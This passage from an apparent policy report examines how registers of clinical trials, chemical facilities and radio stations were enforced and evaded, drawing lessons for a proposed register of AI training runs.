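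Campaigners have tried persuasion, with modest results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign aimed at 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026. The campaign had no comparison group, so some of that gain might have happened anyway.

About 70 per cent of trials now have results on the register although nobody has paid a fine, so most of this compliance must come from other pressures, plausibly habit, reputation and the wish for NIH grants. AI developers don't depend on public grants, so it would be rash to expect the same compliance from them. A rule that relied on a large fine would need an authority willing to impose it.

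Outsiders can apply pressure only because the register is public. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a website, still active in November 2026, that names sponsors with overdue trials and tallies the fines the government could have imposed. The American reports on AI training would have gone only to the government, so nobody outside it would have known if officials had failed to chase missing reports.

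### Late entries, endless trials and switched outcomes

Some researchers register a trial only after it has begun or even ended. *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy*, a 2026 paper on an Egyptian surgical trial, describes its registration as retrospective. An ethics committee approved the trial in October 2024, and the researchers submitted their entry to ClinicalTrials.gov in December 2025. They write that they changed no outcomes after enrolment began. That may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the register. The paper also shows that at least one journal will still publish a trial registered late.

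Some sponsors postpone the deadline for reporting results. It falls one year after a completion date that the sponsor enters, so a finished trial still listed as "ongoing" never becomes overdue. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who found that some researchers did this on purpose to avoid disclosure.

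American law offers a partial remedy by holding sponsors to their own entries. If a trial looks overdue on the register, the sponsor is in breach, even if someone just forgot to update a date. This gives sponsors a reason to fix mistakes that make them look late, but not mistakes that make them look punctual. Catching the second kind requires outside evidence that the trial has ended, such as a published paper. A training register would have the same weakness if its later duties began when the developer declared a run finished.

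Registration should expose outcome switching more easily than any other abuse, and Ben Goldacre's COMPare project at Oxford tested whether journals were catching it. For every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, the team compared the reported outcomes with those in the protocol or register entry. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal, and the journals printed 23 of the letters. Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, so COMPare objected only to changes that the papers did not declare. All five journals had committed to good reporting standards, and their editors could have made the same comparison before publication.

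The comparison depends on knowing what an entry originally contained. Sponsors can edit their ClinicalTrials.gov entries at any time, and they need to, because plans and contacts change. But the register publicly keeps every earlier version with its date, and sponsors cannot delete an entry once it is public. A sponsor who changes the primary outcome after seeing the data therefore leaves a dated record of the change. This version history is inexpensive to keep and is probably the feature most worth copying for AI. If the developer of the example run planned 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and later changed the figure, an official could see both numbers and ask why. The history doesn't help if the first version was filed after the results came in.

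None of these checks finds a trial that nobody registered. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials* looked for such trials by starting with papers published in a psychology journal. The team checked each paper for a registration number, wrote up to three times to authors who gave none, and searched several registers for a match. This method works well for published trials, but it misses any trial that is neither registered nor published. An equivalent search for AI models would miss any model that a company never releases.

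### Did registration change the results?

Evidence that registration changed what trials reported comes from a 2015 study by Kaplan and Irvin of large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of 25 published from 2000 onwards, after ClinicalTrials.gov opened, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Registration would produce this kind of fall if researchers had previously chosen their primary outcome after seeing the data, because it publicly commits them to one in advance.

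The difference is too large to be due to chance, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and much else in heart medicine changed over the same decades. Patients in the later trials were already receiving better ordinary care, which left less room for a new treatment to improve on it, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Registration was also a weak obligation in 2000, and Zarin and colleagues found that vague and missing outcomes were still common five years later. Registration probably explains part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. A stronger test would compare trials with and without a registered outcome from the same years, but even then, the researchers who register might be the more careful ones.

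### Whether stronger oversight followed

Disclosure duties grew from a description of some drug trials in 1997 to results for many more in 2007, and clear rules with heavy penalties followed in 2017. The register's contribution to that growth is harder to establish. By the summer of 2005, according to Zarin and colleagues, worries about undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx had increased public demand for information about trials. Senators had introduced a bill on access to trials that February, before the rush to register trials by the journals' deadline. So scandal contributed at least as much to the push for the 2007 law as anything officials had learned from entries.

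The register more clearly influenced what came later. DeVito and colleagues needed it to show that sponsors were breaking the law, and the FDA used it to identify the 3,000 trials in its reminders of March 2026. This added attention has led to warnings and a public list of Pre-Notices, but no fines so far.

The FDA has had the power to stop dangerous drug trials since the 1960s. A sponsor that wants to test an unapproved drug must send the agency its plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. The 1997 law that led to ClinicalTrials.gov only added registration for some of the trials already going through this process. AI training has no such permission system, so a register of training runs would have to start without the list of applicants that the FDA already had.

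## Chemical facilities: who is covered, who never files, and what inspections add

Outsiders found the gaps in the clinical trials register mostly by comparing it with published papers. Chemical plants leave better evidence because they stay in one place, trade by the tonne and keep stock that an inspector can measure. Governments still differ greatly in how much they check what plants report. American officials check few of the pollution figures factories send them, and under an anti-terrorism scheme they inspected only the sites they judged most dangerous. European Union officials review a growing sample of companies' safety files, and international inspectors visit factories around the world under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

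### Pollution reports that companies write themselves

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed and injured thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Its emergency inventory rules require businesses to tell state and local authorities each year which hazardous chemicals they store and how much, so that fire crews can prepare. Its Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to estimate how much of each listed chemical they released into air, water and land, and to report the amounts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and their state. EPA publishes the release figures, but the storage reports stay in state and local files, and in some states a member of the public can ask about only one named site at a time.

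The release inventory first covered manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees that made, imported or processed over 25,000 pounds a year of a listed chemical, or used over 10,000 pounds. In *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, Peach (1991) gave the Senate an early assessment from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. More than 19,000 facilities had reported for 1988, but at least 36 per cent of those required to report had not. By March 1990 EPA's regional offices had identified 403 of the missing facilities, issued 209 complaints and resolved 68. The Act gave EPA no explicit power to inspect, so its staff had to use powers from other environmental laws. They had reviewed the data at 27 of the facilities that filed, about one in 700, and found missing reports and poor estimates.

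Many of the missing firms may not have known about the duty to file. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, argued that firms fail to file as much from ignorance as from evasion. A factory's managers may know a chemical only by its trade name and not realise that it is on the list. When Minnesota searched for non-filers, it found many, but they tended to be small polluters and hardly changed the totals. The operators of an AI registry could not assume that omissions would matter so little, because so few companies train very large models that one missing entry might be the year's largest run.

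### Whether the reported fall in pollution was real

Reported releases fell by 54 per cent between 1998 and 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). Within that period, Borst (2025), in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden’s term*, reports a rise from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023. Publicity probably explains some of the long decline. Peach describes a large chemical company that planned to cut its emissions by almost 90 per cent after being listed among the top air polluters for 1987. But a company can also report lower releases by changing how it estimates them, and the inventory doesn't distinguish this from a real reduction.

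De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA air monitors. If plants had cut their emissions as much as they reported, the monitors should have recorded a similar improvement. The monitors did not always record one, even where the reported drops were large. This comparison can't show that a particular plant misreported, since a monitor may also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories.

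They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large sets of measurements, low first digits are more common than high ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

where P(d) is the share of numbers that begin with the digit d. About 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. A quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs to grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so figures spread over a wide range of sizes begin with 1 more often. Invented numbers often don't follow the pattern. Where the monitor readings for a chemical showed the expected decline from low digits to high, de Marchi and Hamilton looked for the same decline in the companies' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for them.

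*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) is more reassuring. It found that total releases at 7,684 sites fit Benford's law closely, and presents this as evidence that the data contain no widespread errors or manipulation. Both findings could be right, because a problem with one chemical may not show up in the total. The digit test also can't detect a uniform understatement. If every company reported half its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, and only an outside measurement would reveal the problem.

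Entries can improve without more inspection, as reports on lead later did. In 2001 EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead from the usual 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year to 100. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law and found that the figures became more accurate after this rule, although the chance of an audit and the expected penalty had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule led companies to invest in tracking lead, and that the public had become more aware of its dangers.

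EPA staff can also catch some errors without visiting a site. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes searches for sites that hold large amounts of a chemical that evaporates easily but report small air releases, and for sites whose figures differ significantly from those they reported to another EPA programme. These checks cost little, but they can't find a site that has never filed with anyone.

### A questionnaire for sorting chemical sites

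After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or attack a chemical plant. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered 322 chemicals and set threshold quantities for each, depending on whether the danger was theft, sabotage or release. A site that held a threshold quantity of any of these chemicals had to fill in an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen.

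DHS used the questionnaire answers to decide which sites were high-risk. The other sites had nothing more to do. DHS placed each high-risk site in one of four tiers and required it to submit a vulnerability assessment, then a security plan. It inspected the site before approving the plan. Completing the questionnaire was a kind of registration, while the approval of security plans was closer to licensing. According to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), DHS had received more than 50,000 questionnaires by September 2015. It was then treating 3,182 sites as high-risk and had inspected 2,607 of them.

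This arrangement spared low-risk sites most of the paperwork and let DHS send inspectors where they mattered most. But DHS could sort only the sites that filed. In theory it could shut down a site that broke the rules, but Insurance Journal (2013) reported that the department did not investigate sites that had not filed.

### The explosion at West, Texas

The West Fertilizer Company supplied farmers around West, a small town in central Texas. It stored ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that does not burn by itself but makes fires fiercer and can explode when heated in a confined space. On the evening of 17 April 2013 its fertiliser building caught fire, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded at around 7:51. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. It damaged or destroyed nearly 200 homes, an apartment complex, a nursing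 home and three schools, which were empty at that hour.

The company did report its stock to some authorities in 2012, listing 270 tons of ammonium nitrate and 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas also used as fertiliser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*. It gave the ammonium nitrate figure to the Texas health department as part of the emergency inventory. EPA's accident-prevention programme covered the ammonia but not the ammonium nitrate. The plan the company filed under that programme in 2011 included earthquakes among the major hazards, but not fire or explosion.

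The company had never sent a Top-Screen to DHS. CSB estimates that the company held at most 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate when the fire began, 60 times the 2,000-pound threshold for this type of fertiliser. Early news reports, including one by ProPublica, gave the threshold as 400 pounds, which applies to a more explosive type.

Even so, officials disagree about whether the company broke the rule. CSB says it had to file. DHS officials were less sure when they spoke to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for *Chemical Safety* (2014). The 2,000-pound threshold counted only fertiliser in transport packaging, such as bulk bags or tank cars, and DHS had not visited the site after the explosion to find out how the company had stored its fertiliser. Much of it was in a plywood bin and would not count, but there was also a loaded railcar on the site. The company filed late, after DHS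 contacted it, and DHS issued no citation.

CSB argues that if the company had filed on time, a DHS visit might have drawn attention to the way it stored the fertiliser. That is possible, but DHS classed only a small minority of sites as high-risk, and its inspectors were checking for weak security rather than storage hazards such as wooden bins. The Texas authorities did have the company's report, but this did not prevent the disaster. CSB attributes the responders' deaths partly to their limited knowledge of ammonium nitrate and the lack of any advance plan for a fire at the site.

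The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, was better placed to act because it had rules on storing ammonium nitrate. The rules were old and still allowed wooden buildings, but they gave its inspectors a reason to visit. OSHA told GAO that it lacked the information to target sites that stored the chemical. DHS was not sharing its list with OSHA, although DHS officials knew of nothing that prohibited this.

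### Comparing the lists

GAO compared three lists of Texas sites that had reported ammonium nitrate, one each from the state health department, the state chemist (who regulates fertiliser sales) and DHS. Together, the lists included 189 sites.

| Lists on which a site appeared | Sites |
|---|---|
| Health department only | 78 |
| State chemist only | 33 |
| DHS only | 28 |
| Health department and state chemist | 26 |
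| Health department and DHS | 6 |
| State chemist and DHS | 1 |
| All three | 17 |

Nearly three-quarters of the sites appeared on only one list. Each filing requirement had its own thresholds and exemptions, so a site missing from a list had not necessarily failed to file. After the explosion, DHS compared its own records with Texas data and wrote to 106 sites that might have missed a filing. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria. Some mismatches can also arise when a company gives different agencies different names or addresses.

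The overlap between two lists can also give a rough idea of how many sites are on neither. In Alabama, GAO found 57 sites on the state's list and 71 on the DHS list, with 37 on both, or 91 sites in all. The state had listed 52 per cent of the sites known to DHS. If it had listed the same share of all sites, the true total would be 57 ÷ 0.52, or about 109, leaving about 18 on neither list. This estimate is shaky because the reporting duties differed and some sites, such as farms, might be exempt from both. The method would work better with two lists meant to cover the same sites and compiled independently.

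### What changed after West, and the lapse of 2023

In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to share more chemical data and review their rules. DHS and EPA began comparing their records, and OSHA issued guidance on storing ammonium nitrate. OSHA also narrowed a retail exemption that had kept West's ammonia outside its main process-safety standard, but a federal court struck down the change in 2016. CSB recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate to its accident-prevention programme, but EPA has not done so.

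Texas gave fire officials the power to inspect ammonium nitrate sites and fine them up to a few thousand dollars. According to the Texas Tribune (2016), bills that would have penalised improper storage and let a state body write new rules made no progress. CSB found that another new Texas law only wrote existing reporting requirements into statute. Fifteen deaths and a well-documented failure to file had led to better data sharing and more inspection, but few new rules on how companies must store the chemical.

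The anti-terrorism scheme ended ten years later, when its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023) quotes the government's announcement that about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by the rules. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ran the scheme. Its director at the time, Jen Easterly, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that the risk was growing every day.

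The chemical industry's main associations wanted the scheme back, and 3E, a chemical-compliance company, describes an attempt to revive it through the annual defence bill, but Congress does not appear to have restored it. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that the agency cannot carry out inspections, enforce existing security plans or require sites to report their chemicals, and can offer only voluntary help. Without new filings, its list of sites will become less accurate each year as companies open, close and change their stock. CFATS ended because Congress had given it an expiry date, unlike the American order on AI reporting, which a president revoked.

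### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union gives chemical companies a stronger reason to register. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it before selling it. The regulation's term for this is "no data, no market". The company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and hazards, and larger tonnages require more tests.

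ECHA first checks, largely by software, that the company has supplied every required item. If nothing is missing, ECHA must issue a registration number, even if the science is weak. REACH is therefore a registration scheme for most substances, although it also requires specific permission to use some of the most dangerous ones. Judging whether a dossier's contents meet the legal standard requires a separate compliance check, in which ECHA's staff read the dossier.

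ECHA's report for 2017 covered 1,952 such checks since 2008. According to a summary by Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, important safety information was missing in "the vast majority of cases", often on harm to unborn children or damage to genes. In 2017, ECHA asked for more data after 151 of 222 checks (68 per cent). It mostly chose substances it already had concerns about, so the share for all dossiers might be lower. But two German government agencies looked at chemicals sold in high volumes and found that only 31 per cent had compliant dossiers, Food Packaging Forum reports.

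REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 per cent of dossiers. The European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019) announced a plan to examine all registrations by 2027 and to raise the legal minimum for compliance checks. The minimum rose to 20 per cent in 2020. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports that ECHA had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5 per cent of the total, by the end of 2025. ECHA has checked a larger share of registrations for substances at 100 tonnes or more a year, reaching 34 per cent by the end of 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

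Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 ECHA checks that year led to 208 requests for more data. ECHA also assessed 241 replies to its requests, some of them from earlier years, and found 70 per cent sufficient. It referred the others to national authorities, which handle enforcement. These checks get companies to supply missing information, but by then a company may have been selling the substance for years. The rule meant to keep companies without data off the market mostly blocks those that leave out required items.

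### Declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. It also covers ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Each government collects information from its companies and declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each government must also declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plants that have made them since 1946.

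The treaty ranks chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors. A state may make these only in tiny amounts, for purposes such as medical research. The main rules for civilian industry are as follows.

| Chemicals made at a plant | Government must declare the plant above | OPCW may inspect above | Notice of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Schedule 2 chemicals, such as an ink ingredient that can also make mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
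| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, governments declare plans as well as past output. The forecast for the next year is due 60 days before that year begins, and a government must declare any extra activity it plans later at least five days before the activity starts. A register of training runs would need a similar rule for runs that developers decide on at short notice.

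In a routine inspection, OPCW staff tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs that it is making banned chemicals. They may also take samples. The host government cannot refuse. The OPCW could visit roughly 5,000 sites, and it carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year. It visits riskier plants more often, so an ordinary chemical factory may go decades without an inspection.

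Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a member suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection at any location in that country, declared or not. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

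No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it was cleared. The threat of one may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in autumn 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The declaration was incomplete, but it achieved a great deal. By June 2014, during a civil war, an international mission had shipped the last of the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction.

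The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to resolve the gaps in Syria's declaration. The team interviewed Syrian officials, studied documents and took samples. It found traces of nerve agents or related chemicals in some samples from places where Syria had declared none. Syria amended its declaration many times, once to add a plant for making the poison ricin. It also held up talks for more than two years by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

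In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had either kept some of its stock or made more. Its forces also used chlorine. Because chlorine is a common industrial chemical, it is not on any of the treaty's schedules, but using it as a weapon is illegal.

The inspectors had unusually broad rights in Syria because a Security Council resolution backed their access to undeclared sites. They could show the government's declaration was wrong, but they could not complete it without honest documents and witnesses. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the OPCW back. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared.

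### What thresholds, shared data and inspection each did

West Fertilizer already held far more than the threshold quantity, so a lower threshold would not have brought it to DHS's attention. The duty to file also depended on packaging, which nobody could determine from the amount alone. A duty to register AI training runs would likewise be easier to enforce if it depended on something outsiders can observe. The chemical weapons treaty sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, so its inspectors know about many more plants than they have the resources to visit.

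Sharing data cost by far the least of the three. Texas held a storage report that could have led DHS to West a year earlier, but nobody compared the lists until after the explosion. Such comparisons need consistent names for companies and sites, and they identify only possible violators. They are also of little use unless the information reaches an agency with the power and staff to act on it, which for West was probably OSHA.

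Inspections mainly made filings more accurate. ECHA's checks show that a company can complete every field and still omit important evidence, and that many companies supply it when asked. Inspections are less useful for finding parties that never filed, because inspectors usually start from the register. A challenge inspection in principle doesn't have to, but it still requires someone to suspect a particular site already. Inspectors of AI data centres would likewise need outside leads to find an undeclared cluster.

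## Radio spectrum: a register that could not refuse anyone

Anyone with a receiver can pick up an undeclared radio station, whereas an undeclared factory may stay hidden until somebody suspects it. Governments have therefore found it fairly easy to learn which transmitters exist. It is harder to decide what to do when two registered stations interfere with each other. From 1912 to 1927, the United States relied on little more than a list of stations, and an international register of satellite frequencies still ranks claims mostly by the order in which they arrive.

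### A licence that worked as registration

A station transmits at a chosen frequency, and listeners tune their receivers to it. If two nearby stations use the same or nearly the same frequency, their signals interfere and listeners may hear neither properly. Early laws often gave a wavelength instead of a frequency. Wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency, so 300 metres corresponds to about 1,000 kilohertz (kHz).

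In *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912), the U.S. Congress made it an offence to send radio signals across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Each licence recorded the station's owner, location, purpose, wavelengths and hours, with enough detail to estimate its range. An unlicensed operator risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the equipment. The Act also gave distress calls from ships priority over all other signals and barred private stations from the band between 600 and 1,600 metres.

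Only American citizens and companies could hold a licence, but the Secretary had to give one to any of them who applied, as the Attorney General told him in October 1912. Before the vote, a House committee had explained that the licensing section "provides for an enumeration of the wireless stations", much like the papers the government already issued to more than 25,000 merchant ships. The licence was therefore a registration with a few mandatory standards attached.

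This worked well for several years, because there were more frequencies than stations. Then, in November 1920, a station in Pittsburgh began broadcasting regular programmes. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 broadcasters, according to *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990). The Commerce Department at first put them all on a single frequency, 833 kHz, so stations in the same city had to take turns.

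### Hoover v. Intercity Radio

The Intercity Radio Company sent telegraph messages by radio between New York and other cities. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover refused to issue another. He said he could not find a wavelength the company could use without interfering with government and private stations, and that the decision was his to make.

The company sued and won. The D.C. Circuit's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) relied on the committee report and the Attorney General's opinion, and held that the Secretary had no discretion over who got a licence. He had to assign a wavelength, but he could choose the one that would cause the least interference. The judges thought Congress had meant to reduce interference rather than prevent it.

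Hoover used his remaining discretion to spread the stations over about 70 channels in 1923, and later 96, each 10 kHz from the next. When the channels filled up, he made stations share hours. Then he defied the ruling and stopped processing new applications. The number of stations hardly changed in the three years to November 1925. By then there were almost 600, with 175 applications waiting, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U.S.*

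Newcomers could still start broadcasting by buying a station, since the department routinely transferred the licence to the buyer. The Chicago Tribune bought one for $50,000 in 1924. Hoover was therefore running a licensing system under a registration law, and it lasted because most broadcasters cooperated. It worked well enough to weaken the case for a new law. In a memoir that Hazlett quotes, Hoover recalled members of Congress saying, "it is working well, so why bother?"

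### United States v. Zenith

The Zenith Radio Corporation, near Chicago, had a licence to broadcast on a wavelength of 332.4 metres from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began to broadcast at other times and on 329.5 metres, one of six wavelengths that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government prosecuted the company.

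Zenith admitted the facts and was acquitted in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (N.D. Illinois District Court, 1926). Judge Wilkerson found that Congress had written the regulations itself and had not let the Secretary add to them. He also found no rule from Congress telling the Secretary how to divide time between Zenith and General Electric. Zenith's broadcasts seemed to fall under a clause of the Act that carried a $100 penalty, but the government had charged the company with the more serious offence of operating outside its licence.

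This went further than the Intercity ruling, which had let the Secretary pick a wavelength. Hoover did not appeal. He asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and on 8 July 1926 the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, agreed that the Secretary could not control a station's frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up trying to regulate radio and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

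### The rush of 1926 and the Radio Act of 1927

Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven and a half months. Existing stations raised their power, lengthened their hours and moved to better frequencies. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that with so many stations broadcasting, "nobody could be heard."

In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which set up a five-member Federal Radio Commission. The commission could grant or refuse licences of up to three years, depending on whether a station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and it could set frequencies, power and hours. In its first annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) said it had found 732 stations on 89 wavelengths, an average of about eight on each, with 41 of the stations on or overlapping Canada's channels. Another count put 129 stations between the authorised frequencies,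 where each interfered with the channels on either side as well as any station on its own frequency.

The register was probably still close to complete, because a licence was free, nobody could be refused one, and a station without one risked losing its equipment. But the entries were no longer accurate about where and when stations broadcast. At least 129 of the 732 stations, or 18 per cent, were using frequencies that the department would never have assigned, and that count excludes stations that had jumped to another regular channel.

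The old list was useful to the new commission. In April 1927 the commission gave temporary permits to every broadcaster that held a licence under the 1912 Act, and sent them all a questionnaire about their service and plans. The permits covered only regular frequencies, so the 129 stations moved back to those within about ten days. Full reassignments followed in June. Without a record of who the broadcasters were, the commission would have taken much longer to start, though it could have found most of them by listening.

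Stronger oversight clearly followed registration in this case, in large part because the register itself had failed. Congress had considered dozens of radio bills since 1921 without passing one. It acted once listeners could hear the interference at home.

### Did radio need a regulator?

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the 1927 Act by scarcity, reasoning that there is room for only so many stations, so somebody has to choose among them. In *The Federal Communications Commission*, the economist Coase (1959) replied that almost everything in an economy is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, for example, but instead of choosing the user, the government enforces property rights and the land goes to whoever will pay most. Coase thought that Congress could have done the same with frequencies and had misunderstood the problem.

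Hazlett agrees about the remedy but not about the misunderstanding. Stations were already selling at prices that plainly included the frequency. In September 1926 AT&T sold a New York station for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for its channel. Senators questioned officials about these sales, so they knew a market existed.

Courts were also beginning to protect frequencies. In the autumn of 1926 a Chicago station moved to within 40 kHz of WGN, the Tribune's station, which sued in state court. Judge Francis Wilson compared WGN to a business with an established name, or a landowner with rights to a stream. He found that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kHz away. The federal commission chose the same separation for local stations the following year.

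On Hazlett's account, Congress acted to stop such rights from taking hold. The large broadcasters wanted protection from new competitors, which they could not get from the 1912 Act or the courts. At a national conference in 1925, they had asked that no more licences be issued and voted down a plan to widen the broadcasting band. Politicians wanted influence over a powerful medium. The 1927 Act gave both groups something, and Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the airwaves fall into disorder to get it passed. The commission's early decisions fit this account, since the commission sent stations back to their old assignments, which favoured the incumbents, and refused to widen the band.

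In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) examined the congressional debates and found a different worry, that one company would buy up the stations and decide what Americans could hear. Senator James Couzens pressed this concern about Chicago, and Representative Luther Johnson observed that a rival can always start another newspaper but not always another station. Moss and Fein accept that speeches may hide motives. But it is hard to see why the incumbents would have asked for the Act's ban on foreign licence holders, which reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations.

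Hazlett's argument is stronger than Coase's, because the record of sales and questions shows that Congress understood the property option. The evidence about motive is weaker. The WGN ruling was a preliminary order from one trial court, and the bill that became the Radio Act was already before Congress in the session that ended in July, four months before the ruling. Hoover had been asking for such a law since the early 1920s. Legislators probably feared monopoly, and large broadcasters were probably happy to use that fear.

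Both sides accept that the 1912 register could not settle a dispute between two stations with equally valid entries. A judge, a buyer or a commission had to decide which station would give way. Hazlett's history is also a reason to be cautious about stricter rules that follow a register, because the firms already on it may support those rules to keep others out.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

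Radio signals from satellites cross borders, so no single country can assign the frequencies. Governments file their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that keeps the Master International Frequency Register. In most commercial bands, earlier filings have priority, and later applicants have to work out with earlier ones how to avoid interfering with them. ITU staff check that a filing is complete and fits the treaty's table of permitted uses. They don't assess whether the operator has the money, the rockets or the intention to launch.

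An early place in the queue can be very valuable, and filing costs little compared with building a satellite. Governments have therefore filed for many satellites that nobody ever built, known as paper satellites. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no space industry, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. After protests it settled for fewer and leased positions to foreign companies. In 1997 the ITU's member states began to require operators to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company, to show that they had more than a plan.

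Large constellations opened another gap in the rules. An operator has seven years from filing to bring its frequencies into use, and for a long time one satellite in orbit was enough to do this for a whole constellation. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. In late December 2025 China filed for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. Together they would have more than ten times as many satellites as were then working in orbit.

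Since a 2019 conference, operators in the main commercial bands have had to launch a set share of a constellation by each of three further deadlines. The deadlines below assume that the clock for CTC-1 started in December 2025.

| Years after filing | Required in orbit | For CTC-1 | Due by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | At least one satellite | 1 | 2032 |
| 9 | 10 per cent | 9,672 | 2034 |
| 12 | 50 per cent | 48,357 | 2037 |
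| 14 | 100 per cent | 96,714 | 2039 |

If an operator misses one of the last three deadlines, the ITU cuts its entry to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the nine-year deadline, twice the number at twelve years, or the actual number at fourteen. If China had launched 1,000 CTC-1 satellites by the end of 2034, its entry would fall from 96,714 to 10,000. The rule works because other countries can track satellites and check the count. But a speculative filing can complicate everyone else's plans for most of a decade before anything happens to it.

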